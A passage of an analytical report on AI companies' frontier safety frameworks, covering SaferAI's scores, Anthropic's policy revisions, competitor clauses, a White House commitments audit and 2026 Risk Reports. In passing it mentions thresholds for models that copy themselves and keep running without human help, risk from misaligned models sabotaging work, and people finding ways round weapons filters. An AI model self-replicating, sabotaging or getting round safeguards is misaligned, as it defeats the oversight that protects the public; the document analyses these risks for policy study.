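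*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the organisation SaferAI, scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A typical criterion is whether a company defines the maximum risk it will accept in each area.

Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for the highest possible standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase such as "may consider". One researcher made the initial assessment for three of the four dimensions and a second did so for governance, then two others checked all the scores for consistency. The researchers weighted individual criteria by importance and gave the four dimensions equal weight. The results for eight of the companies were:

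| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
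| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |

Of the remaining four, G42 scored 24%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. The median for all 12 was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could improve a great deal without developing new practices. The researchers regard the benchmark as aspirational, since nuclear power and aviation have had decades to develop their methods.

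Anthropic's first place was for version 2.2 of its framework, from May 2025, which predates its current rule on risks and benefits. The ranking therefore can't show whether the new rule made the framework better or worse.

The method has broader limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored what companies promised, so a company could do well by describing a process it runs badly or ignores. They noted that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying safety document, despite a commitment to share test results. They also scored whether a process was present more than how good it was, so a company could earn credit for defining a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model in time. The results also depend on what evaluators measure. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a project that assesses more than the frameworks,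 gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

Averaging can also hide a clause that cancels many others. A framework could score 75% on each of 64 criteria and 0% on an equally weighted 65th, because it lets executives ignore the rest whenever they expect large benefits. It would average about 74%, yet might restrain nobody when a difficult decision came. A close reading of who may override whom would catch this, but it would be a poor way to compare 12 companies on hundreds of details, so the two methods work best together.

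The evaluation includes details of the 2025 frameworks of companies other than the leading three. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. This builds a marginal-risk test into the threshold, since a model that only matched a dangerous rival might not meet it. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Under this wording, benefits could justify a material risk, and xAI would not have to shut down the system even if they didn't. Nvidia calculated risk by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability, a formula with no term for benefits.

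Amazon and Microsoft scored highest on the criteria for protecting models from theft and misuse of access, with 74% and 49%. Amazon gave almost three pages of detail, including specific encryption standards, which an auditor could check without judging the benefits of AI. Most companies were much vaguer about how much risk is acceptable, and none expressed it as a combination of a harm's likelihood and severity.

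### Does a net-benefit test hide the tradeoff or expose it?

A company that never mentions benefits still has to weigh them against safety. Bengio and colleagues note that safety can come at the expense of usefulness, giving the example of programming skill, which helps both ordinary users and hackers. A developer could avoid most of the danger by removing most of the skill. When it keeps the skill and adds safeguards that sometimes fail, it has decided that the usefulness is worth some risk.

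OpenAI's leaders make the same kind of decision when they accept a remaining risk as sufficiently small. As with flying, no risk would be worth accepting if the model were useless, so its usefulness must have influenced the decision, even though OpenAI doesn't have to mention it. Anthropic's rule requires the company to put its judgement on record, where employees and outsiders can dispute it and compare it with earlier reports. If Anthropic accepts a certain risk for the sake of medical research in one report, and twice that risk for the same research in the next, readers can ask it to explain the difference. A company that only declares its safeguards sufficient gives readers less to compare.

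On this view, critics of net-benefit tests are objecting to the more candid company. The requirement to admit significant absolute risk supports this view, because it prevents Anthropic from calling a dangerous model safe merely on the grounds that other models are equally dangerous.

The opposing argument is that a judgement can be public and still be impossible to check. Suppose outside testers spend an afternoon getting a model to explain how to make a biological weapon. OpenAI would struggle to maintain that it had sufficiently minimised the risk. Anthropic could accept the finding, raise its estimate of the risk, and reply that the benefits still outweighed it. Nobody could refute this without a figure for the benefits or an agreed way to calculate one. The dispute would shift from a specific failure of safeguards to the value of AI to the whole world, and the company could prolong it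 indefinitely.

The test can also miss the most important practical choice, which is usually whether to release a model now or later with better safeguards. The earlier hypothetical model, with an expected benefit of 20 units and an expected loss of 10, passes a net-benefit test by 10 units. If the benefits arrive evenly over two years, and three more months of work would cut the expected loss to 4, waiting would reduce the benefit to 17.5 units but raise the net gain to 13.5. Waiting is better, but a company that considered only whether the benefits justified the risks could approve an immediate release. Anthropic's policy doesn't require the company to compare release with delay.

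The 2025 frameworks don't support the idea that companies are vaguer about how much risk they accept when they pair safety with benefits. Meta scored highest on defining acceptable risk, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%, while almost all the others scored below 10%. Meta and xAI both let benefits influence some releases, and xAI specified that it wanted to prevent catastrophes causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This is weak evidence, because there are few companies and their scores are low.

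Anthropic's own text fits the suspicion better. It defines some dangers in great detail, including what would count as a doubling in the rate of AI progress. It requires only an explanation of the benefits, of unspecified length and form, plus one further item when marginal risk is part of the argument. A reader would learn that the company had accepted a danger in return for some benefit, but might not learn how large the benefit was or who would receive it.

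An explicit test seems to reveal that a company is making a tradeoff, but not on what terms. That is better than making the same tradeoff silently, provided the test doesn't replace a limit that would have stopped the release. Anthropic could clarify the terms in its Risk Reports, without amending its policy, by identifying who benefits, estimating what they would lose if the company waited three months, and describing a risk it would not take for any benefit.

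## What changed from one version to the next

At Anthropic, a judgement about risks and benefits replaced a limit that could have stopped a release. In its first framework, in September 2023, the company promised to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, in the same version that introduced the judgement. The timing alone doesn't show that one change caused the other. If benefits were the cause, we would expect Anthropic to have cited them when it loosened its rules, both in 2026 and in earlier revisions.

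Anthropic's history is the easiest to check because the company publishes a changelog and usually gives reasons for its changes. It has revised its policy eight times, and on 2 December 2026 it still listed the July version as the latest.

### The promise to pause and its first revisions

In 2023, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures, according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. The company allowed one narrow exception, for an "extreme emergency". Williams and Freund give the company's example of such an emergency, in which a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

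Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that could copy itself and keep itself running without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. The first major revision, in October 2024, turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but no automatic safeguards. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, but had come to believe that this level of ability did not call for the stricter safeguards. Anthropic may have been wrong about that, but its argument was about risk, not benefits.

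The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research, because progress might then outpace the company's ability to assess new dangers. It also widened the exception concerning rivals, a change Anthropic left out of its list of notable changes. The company could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, but it would then have to make the case for regulation to the US government.

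Anthropic also reviewed how well it had followed the policy in its first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In one area, it had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. It doubled the time between assessments and dropped the fixed margin. The three-day delay surely did little harm, but a company can loosen a rule this way without anyone mentioning benefits, by falling short of it and then rewriting it to fit what its staff can manage.

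In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme. It also dropped a promise that it now considered needlessly complex, to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one.

### Eight days before a release

On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which applied to models that could help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The standard had already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded theft by any sophisticated insider and by any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3.

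Anthropic called the revision minor. It argued that the main danger at this level was many people using a model without safeguards, and that a trick for defeating the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft. It also said that few employees could steal a model. This is a reasonable argument about which threat is larger, but a thief could also publish the model, giving everyone access to it without safeguards.

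Another possible explanation, given the timing, is that Anthropic could not have met the broader standard by the launch. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, has since said that protecting against sophisticated employees with authorised access was an unrealistic goal in the time available. Both explanations could be true. Neither depends on the good that Claude Opus 4 would do, although Anthropic would have had less reason to settle the matter that week if no launch had been approaching.

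Anthropic wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) that it had "weighed the risks and benefits of frontier model development" when it set its safeguards. It required strong protection against weapons-making partly because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve as much as the ability to make weapons. It set no threshold for cyberattacks, and noted that stricter safeguards might prove unnecessary because defenders could use the same skills. The benefit of better defence therefore had some influence on which dangers got thresholds. But Anthropic also firmly promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so a policy could mention benefits and still set an absolute limit.

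### The rewrite of February 2026

The new version ended the promise to pause and turned several of Anthropic's future obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, including protecting advanced models against theft by the best-equipped states. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. But it removed nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of dangers, along with references to cyberattacks, without explaining why.

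Anthropic gave reasons for the main change beyond its rivals' behaviour. Its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so much time that stronger models were available before the results came in. The political climate had also shifted towards growth and competitiveness. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for a single company, since RAND considered the highest of its own security levels "currently not possible".

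In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic gave competition as the reason for the change. The company admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, "has not yet arisen", but it expected to face that dilemma and was preparing for it.

The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic's models were approaching. The 2025 policy had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower threshold, but said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had done so. Two weeks later, Anthropic dropped the lower threshold and kept only the higher one.

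Crossing the lower threshold would probably not have forced a pause, although the change looks like moving the line just before a model crosses it. The threshold required the ASL-3 security standard, which Anthropic had already put in place, and a written case that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, but the change freed it from having to show that the remaining risk was acceptable, which is harder than describing the risk.

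### Defining a doubling

Anthropic then revised the remaining research threshold twice in five months. In February it set the threshold at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Readers noticed that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect in April, Anthropic specified the rate of progress. That threshold is probably harder to reach, because twice as much research doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress.

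The April version also changed the comparison, so that Anthropic would compare the actual rate of progress with the rate it would expect if AI were not contributing significantly to the research. In July, Anthropic added a requirement that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much.

Suppose progress used to run at 10 units a year and still does with AI's help, but would by now have slowed to 4 without it. Under the April wording, a doubling means reaching 8, so the model meets that part of the test. Under the July wording, it means reaching 20, so the model doesn't. The February wording also required 20, if the pace from 2018 to 2024 was 10 and "progress" referred to the pace of progress rather than to productivity. On these assumptions, the April version lowered the threshold from 20 to 8, and the July version raised it back to 20.

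Anthropic explained that it wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting AI speeds it up further. If AI is only offsetting a slowdown, progress might stay steady. This explanation makes sense, and the revised threshold was within reach. Zinner (2026) reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, on the basis of expected progress. The testing organisation METR found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, according to *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

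Other revisions in 2026 strengthened outside control. The February version introduced Risk Reports, which also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. On 29 April the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review of a Risk Report and gave the trust a veto over the choice of reviewers. In July it committed to disclosing every redaction, but it also stopped showing the complete reports to all regular staff and instead promised to show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on how the policy had changed since the previous report.

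A revision in May is harder to classify because it made one half of the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to meet and the other half harder. In February, the threshold covered models that significantly helped a capable team cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, the damage only has to be comparable to COVID-19, but the model must be able to stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

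### How competitor clauses work

The exceptions of 2023 and 2024 let Anthropic start from strict safeguards and relax them if rivals were careless. Since February 2026 it has started from more modest safeguards and promised to strengthen them in certain situations. The current policy describes three such situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
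| Anthropic has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will have one soon | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those rivals' overall protection | Yes |
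| A rival has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" here means past the threshold for automated AI research, so every revision of that threshold also changed when Anthropic might have to delay.

The promises to delay apply when Anthropic has a large lead or when everyone in the industry is careful, but not in a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the situation Anthropic fears most. If four rivals are close behind and each independently has an 80% chance of having strong safeguards, the chance that all four do is only 41%. Anthropic would also need strong evidence about each rival. It acknowledges that it will often lack this information, and it has no duty to delay when it is unsure.

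The new policy reverses the burden of proof. Anthropic used to need a reason to lower its safeguards, but now it needs evidence about other companies before it is obliged to delay. The clauses could still help if rivals want to be careful and can prove that they are, since each would then have a reason to show the others its safeguards. They offer little protection against a developer that doesn't care about being careful.

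OpenAI's clause works in the older direction, since it only lets the company relax its own requirements. The company promises to stay more protective than the careless rival, but that minimum depends on how protective the rival is. If several companies adopted the same clause, they could all lower their protections to slightly above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI's other main condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would prevent this only if the company could measure the increase.

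### Revisions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The first version of OpenAI's framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk after safeguards scored "medium" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this score with a judgement about whether its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger under the framework, saying that other policies would cover it, and added the clause about rivals because of competition. The tightening of August 2026, after the Astra tests, was by contrast a response to new evidence of risk.

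Google DeepMind's first version followed in May 2024. In February 2025 the company recommended a level of security for each dangerous capability. It also warned that some safeguards do society little good unless the whole industry adopts them, and that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Anthropic made much the same argument a year later. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

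Google DeepMind's argument that security can hold back innovation is the clearest appeal to benefits in any of the three histories. But it is weak evidence that thresholds shift over time, because the company used it to explain where it set a level, not why it later lowered one.

### The reasons Anthropic gave

The table below lists 15 of Anthropic's main changes, with the chief reason the company gave for each. "Impracticability" includes rules that were too rigid, complex or hard to test.

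| Date | Change | Effect on control | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Self-replication threshold becomes a checkpoint | Looser | Better knowledge of risk |
| October 2024 | Time between full assessments doubles | Looser | Impracticability |
| October 2024 | Exception for rivals' behaviour widens | Looser | Competition |
| October 2024 | New threshold for accelerating AI research | Tighter | Better knowledge of risk |
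| March 2025 | Promise to prepare the next level's tests early ends | Looser | Impracticability |
| March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tighter | Clearer wording |
| May 2025 | Security standard excludes more insiders | Looser | Better knowledge of risk |
| February 2026 | Promise to pause ends | Looser | Competition |
| February 2026 | Lower threshold for automated research ends | Looser | Impracticability |
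| February 2026 | Nuclear, radiological and cyber dangers removed | Looser | None |
| February 2026 | Risk Reports begin | Tighter | Better knowledge of risk |
| 2 April 2026 | Research threshold reworded | Mixed | Clearer wording |
| 29 April 2026 | Trust gains power over outside review | Tighter | None |
| May 2026 | Threshold for new weapons reworded | Mixed | Better knowledge of risk |
| July 2026 | Research threshold narrowed | Looser | Clearer wording |

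Nine of the changes loosened control, four tightened it and two did some of each. Anthropic cited better knowledge of risk five times, impracticality three times, clearer wording three times and competition twice, and it gave no reason for two changes. It never gave benefits as the main reason. It came closest in February 2026, when it argued that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to "advance the public benefit", but that point was part of an argument about rivals and wasn't essential to it.

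The totals depend on how the changes are divided and how the reasons are classified. For example, the exclusion of insiders could be classified under impracticability. The changes also differ in importance, and the end of the promise to pause matters more than several of the others combined. If the changes are weighted by importance, competition was probably the main reason for them.

Anthropic's stated reasons may also differ from its real ones, and a business is unlikely to write that it weakened a safeguard to protect its revenue. The direction of the changes offers a partial check. When Anthropic cited better knowledge of risk, it loosened control twice, tightened it twice and did some of each once, which is roughly what we would expect from honest learning. When it cited impracticality or competition, it loosened control all five times, though those reasons could still be sincere.

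None of the nine loosened rules would change if every sentence about benefits were deleted from these policies. Anthropic's history therefore gives little support to the claim that benefits shift thresholds, at least as an explanation of why the old limit disappeared. Benefits mattered more after the company gave up a fixed standard of acceptable risk, because it then needed another basis for deciding whether to go ahead and chose to ask whether the benefits justified the risks.

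### The dispute over February 2026

Much of the anger at the rewrite was about how Anthropic's employees had described the earlier policy, and Mowshowitz collects several examples. When a critic complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus was bound so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

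Hubinger answers that he was explaining where the lines were, not promising they would never move. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that much of the 2023 text and many employees' statements presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgement and includes himself in the criticism.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, complained that the apparent firmness had helped Anthropic dismiss critics, recruit staff who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary promises when governments might have considered stricter laws. Thomas accepts that it played some part in recruitment. He disagrees about the laws, because he saw the voluntary promises as a trial run for regulation.

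Thomas also disclosed that in January 2025 staff could read early discussions of a policy like the new one. That May, Anthropic was still calling its policy "a public commitment". The company may not yet have decided on the change, since Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the new version only very shortly before its release. Still, anyone relying on the promise would have wanted to know that the company was reconsidering it.

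Karnofsky, who was not at Anthropic when it made the original promises, defends the change on its merits. He argues that a company can't know years in advance which safeguards will matter most, so a binding promise may later force it to do the wrong thing. He also thinks that demanding very burdensome safeguards can backfire while governments have so little interest in slowing AI down. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable.

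There is some early evidence for his approach. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that would match everything its outside bug hunters had found. It was only moderately confident of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal did not require it to delay a product, so this non-binding goal did not face the harder test of a conflict with a launch.

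Williams and Freund reacted badly to the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the promise's exception for rivals, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. But they think it could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed any model above a certain capability. These promises would have put it at little disadvantage even if no rival had followed. The objection is good because competition explains why a company might refuse to pause alone, but not why it would refuse to guarantee staff for safety work.

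Mowshowitz agrees that admitting the change early was better than quietly breaking the promise later, but he still considers it a broken promise. He thinks Anthropic should now describe its plans as intentions instead of commitments. His most important objection is that Anthropic can now be the first to cross a threshold, whereas the 2024 exception let it lower its safeguards if a rival had passed one or was about to. He worries that pointing to worse companies could excuse almost any release, and that other developers will become less willing to make sacrifices for safety. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real sacrifice to itself.

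The two sides disagree partly about what a commitment is. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, so the promise was never unbreakable. A revisable promise may still restrain a company if revising it is embarrassing, and Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against weapons-making. But Anthropic could manage those safeguards. It withdrew the promise before reaching the ones it thought it could not manage alone, where outsiders most needed the promise to hold.

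Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". That is different from arguing that Claude would do enough good to justify the danger. Anthropic's leaders did not defend the change by pointing to patients or scientists who needed Claude.

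### Can talk of safety weaken thresholds?

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, blame the language of AI safety. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations have decided for themselves how much risk from AI is acceptable, because no democratic process has done so. In their account, these groups borrow terms from safety engineering but change their meanings, and then use fears of extinction and of an arms race with China to justify rapid adoption. The paper is mainly about military AI, but it also criticises company frameworks.

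One of the borrowed terms is "safety case", which engineers use to mean a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. They show that the system meets a target, often a number, derived from a level of risk that society has accepted. At the least demanding of four standard levels, a protective system may fail on 1% to 10% of the occasions when people need it, and at the most demanding on no more than 0.01%. xAI's limit of one restricted answer in 20, or 5%, would fall in the least demanding level. Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" and gives no figure.

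Khlaaf and West also draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society's representatives should decide which ones are acceptable. Anthropic both estimates the risks and decides which ones are acceptable.

Anthropic's later revisions support part of this argument. In April 2025, ten months before the company ended its promise to pause, Khlaaf and West warned of a race to the bottom. Anthropic's defence also fits their description of safety as a reason to go faster, because the company argued that it had to keep up with its rivals partly to continue its safety research.

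The history gives less support to the claim that this language *weakened* thresholds. Khlaaf and West compare AI frameworks with the standards for nuclear and defence systems, not with earlier AI frameworks. Anthropic never adopted a numerical limit on risk that it could later relax. Without the language of AI safety, the most likely alternative in 2023 was probably no thresholds, not nuclear-style ones. Concern about AI safety also led to the filters against weapons-making, the Risk Reports and the trust's power over outside review.

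Numerical targets would also be harder to apply to AI than to a power plant. A pump that fails once in 10,000 uses will keep failing at about that rate, but a filter that blocks 9,999 of 10,000 attempts to get help with a weapon may fail every time once somebody discovers a reliable way around it. A company could still publish how long skilled testers take to find a way around its filter, which would be more informative than the word "strong".

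Khlaaf and West's strongest argument is about who should decide. A threshold set by law would apply to careless developers as well as careful ones, so it would remove much of the competitive pressure that Anthropic gave as its reason for retreating. Anthropic itself writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and judge whether their safety arguments are good enough.

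## What companies did after promising

No regulator enforces the White House commitments of 2023, so outsiders have had to check whether companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that signed in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, a 2025 paper presented at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society.

The researchers turned the eight items into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point if it had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 that it did what the question described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest. The team ignored leaks and journalism, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it got no credit.

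The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined next. Scores varied even more across the eight items than across the companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Helping people recognise AI-made images and sound | 92% |
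| Reporting what models can and cannot do | 64% |
| Studying harms to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about dangers | 53% |
| Attacking their own models to find weaknesses | 35% |
| AI for society's greatest challenges (item 8) | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Guarding model weights | 23% |

The highest and lowest averages are both slightly too high. Half of the companies make no models that produce images or sound, so they automatically got full marks on that item. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result on any item. On model weights, ten companies scored zero, but the researchers gave full marks to the software company Palantir because, as far as they knew, it doesn't develop frontier models. Counting Palantir as zero lowers the average to 17%, the figure in the paper's summary.

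### Did anyone check the promise to build?

The heading of item 8 is a promise to "develop and deploy" frontier AI, but Wang and colleagues based their questions on the weaker commitments in the paragraph below it. They asked whether each company supported research into AI for society's greatest challenges, supported training for students and workers, and helped citizens understand the technology. Nine companies met the research criterion and eight met the training criterion, but none met the criterion on helping citizens, which gives the average of 35%.

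None of the questions was about whether a company had deployed a frontier model, and Anthropic scored zero on item 8 even though it released several generations of Claude during the period. The researchers also required the research to serve the public instead of profit, so Amazon got no credit for selling AI services to businesses that develop drugs. They were not entirely consistent, since Palantir passed for a partnership with an energy company that looks commercial too. The 35% therefore measures public-spirited projects, and a company could score badly while building and releasing frontier models as fast as it could.

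The scores provide a rough test of whether work on item 8 leads companies to take fewer precautions. The six companies that did best on item 8 passed 67% of the questions on the other seven items, while the five that scored zero on it passed 47%. So companies that did more for society's greatest challenges generally took more precautions, or at least published more about them. But the six include some of the world's richest companies, which can afford both. Anthropic scored zero on item 8 but passed 24 of the other 27 questions, more than any other company.

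### Promises that pay for themselves

A company that sells a frontier model makes money by keeping the promise in item 8's heading. To keep most of the others, it has to pay people to attack its models, run reward schemes or study harms, and may have to wait for their results. We would expect companies to do what is profitable even if they hadn't promised it, and to economise on the other promises.

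The audit partly supports this. Every company published a description of what its models can do. Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces, since such descriptions also attract customers. Only five companies published the results of attacks on their own models.

Cost doesn't fully explain the low scores. Companies have a selfish reason to protect their models' weights, since theft would hurt them, yet weight security had the lowest score. Secrecy probably explains part of this, because describing defences in detail helps thieves. Half of the signatories also scored zero on rewarding people who report flaws, which is cheap for a large company.

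The asymmetry also limits what anyone can learn from companies' continued building. They had strong reasons to release frontier models anyway, so the releases are not evidence that item 8 influenced their decisions. The promise could make a visible difference only when a company had some reason to wait. If it created pressure to go ahead in such a case, executives would probably cite the promise, or the benefits behind it, as a reason. Several decisions in 2026 make it possible to look for such statements.

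### Four pages on benefits

Anthropic has to explain in its Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, so these reports are the most likely place to find a company weighing the two in practice.

Anthropic's February 2026 report devotes about four of its roughly 90 pages before the appendices to benefits, and less than a page to its overall judgement about risks and benefits. A good argument can be short, and Anthropic had several kinds of risk to cover, but the benefits it discussed were those of "Anthropic's operating as a frontier AI company", a much broader subject than the benefits of releasing a particular model.

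Anthropic divided its strategy for producing these benefits into three parts: choosing especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical, and informing the world about AI. Only the first directly concerns what models do for patients, scientists or other users. The other two concern the company's influence and would be reasons to release almost any model that kept Anthropic near the front of the field.

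The benefit of staying at the frontier is much larger than the benefit of a single release, just as the value of all AI to Britain is much larger than the value of one model. Anthropic would probably lose only a small part of its position by holding back one model for three months, and it should weigh only that loss against the harm a delay would prevent.

The argument also makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic's decisions are explained by benefits or by competition. If much of the good Anthropic expects to do depends on its being a leading developer, then keeping up with rivals counts as a benefit. Anthropic could sincerely cite benefits for a decision that competitive pressure had, in effect, already determined.

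Outsiders have examined the risks more closely than the benefits. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the testing organisation METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the February report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. But METR was reviewing the danger of automated AI research, so it did not check the four pages about benefits.

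The second Risk Report, published on 14 August, ran to 186 pages. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it again included a section on the benefits of Anthropic's being a frontier company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in the report. It also disclosed that for eleven months its filters against biological weapons had not covered 133 million conversations between its models and contractors.

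Anthropic still rated the danger of automated AI research "low", but with noticeably less confidence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, explains that the company's best tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its strongest models.

Anthropic still concluded that its models passed a "societal cost-benefit test", according to Webull, an investment platform. This could be right, because a modest rise in risk should not have changed the conclusion if the benefits far exceeded the expected harm in February. But Anthropic's policy has no method for estimating benefits, so readers have no good way to tell how much more risk the company would have accepted.

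The Risk Reports are the clearest case of a company citing its written test, but they are a poor example of the test deciding a release, because most of the models they cover were already in use. In August, Anthropic also disclosed an internal model that was somewhat more capable than its best released one and that it had no plans to release. That might be restraint, or the model might have been too expensive to sell.

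### Holding back Mythos, then releasing Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software. In a separate assessment of the model's alignment, Anthropic put the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to work faster on safeguards to keep risks low.

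Short-term revenue is a poor explanation for Anthropic's decision to restrict its model. Many customers would have paid for the model, and Anthropic turned most of them away while its rivals were only months behind. The restriction did have some commercial value, because treating a model as too dangerous to sell also advertises how capable it is. But a shorter restriction could have brought most of the same publicity.

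Anthropic's framework doesn't explain the decision either. The company had removed references to cyberattacks from the framework two months earlier, so no threshold in it required Anthropic to hold back a model because of its hacking skills. Anthropic did consider benefits, but in deciding who should get the model first, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. This is one of the better uses of a net-benefit test because it compares two ways of releasing the same model instead of only comparing release with no release.

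A restriction that no written rule requires is also easy to lift. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class, with added safeguards to block dangerous requests about hacking, biology and chemistry. According to The Next Web, the company had confidentially filed on 1 June to sell shares in an offering that would value it at nearly $1 trillion. On 5 June it had published a paper urging leading developers to slow down together, though it did not offer to pause alone. The Next Web also reports that the day after the release, Amodei complained that AI was moving at "lightning pace" while policy was moving very slowly.

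A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to put its best product on the market, and Anthropic would have had that reason without any promise to build. The dates also fit an innocent explanation, in which Anthropic spent two months on safeguards and released the model when they were ready. Evidence that testers had asked for more time would favour the commercial explanation, and evidence that the safeguards had met a standard set in advance would favour the innocent one. The later dispute over whether Amazon and others had found a serious way round the safeguards shows that their readiness was at least debatable, but not why Anthropic chose that week.

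### Pauses after accidents

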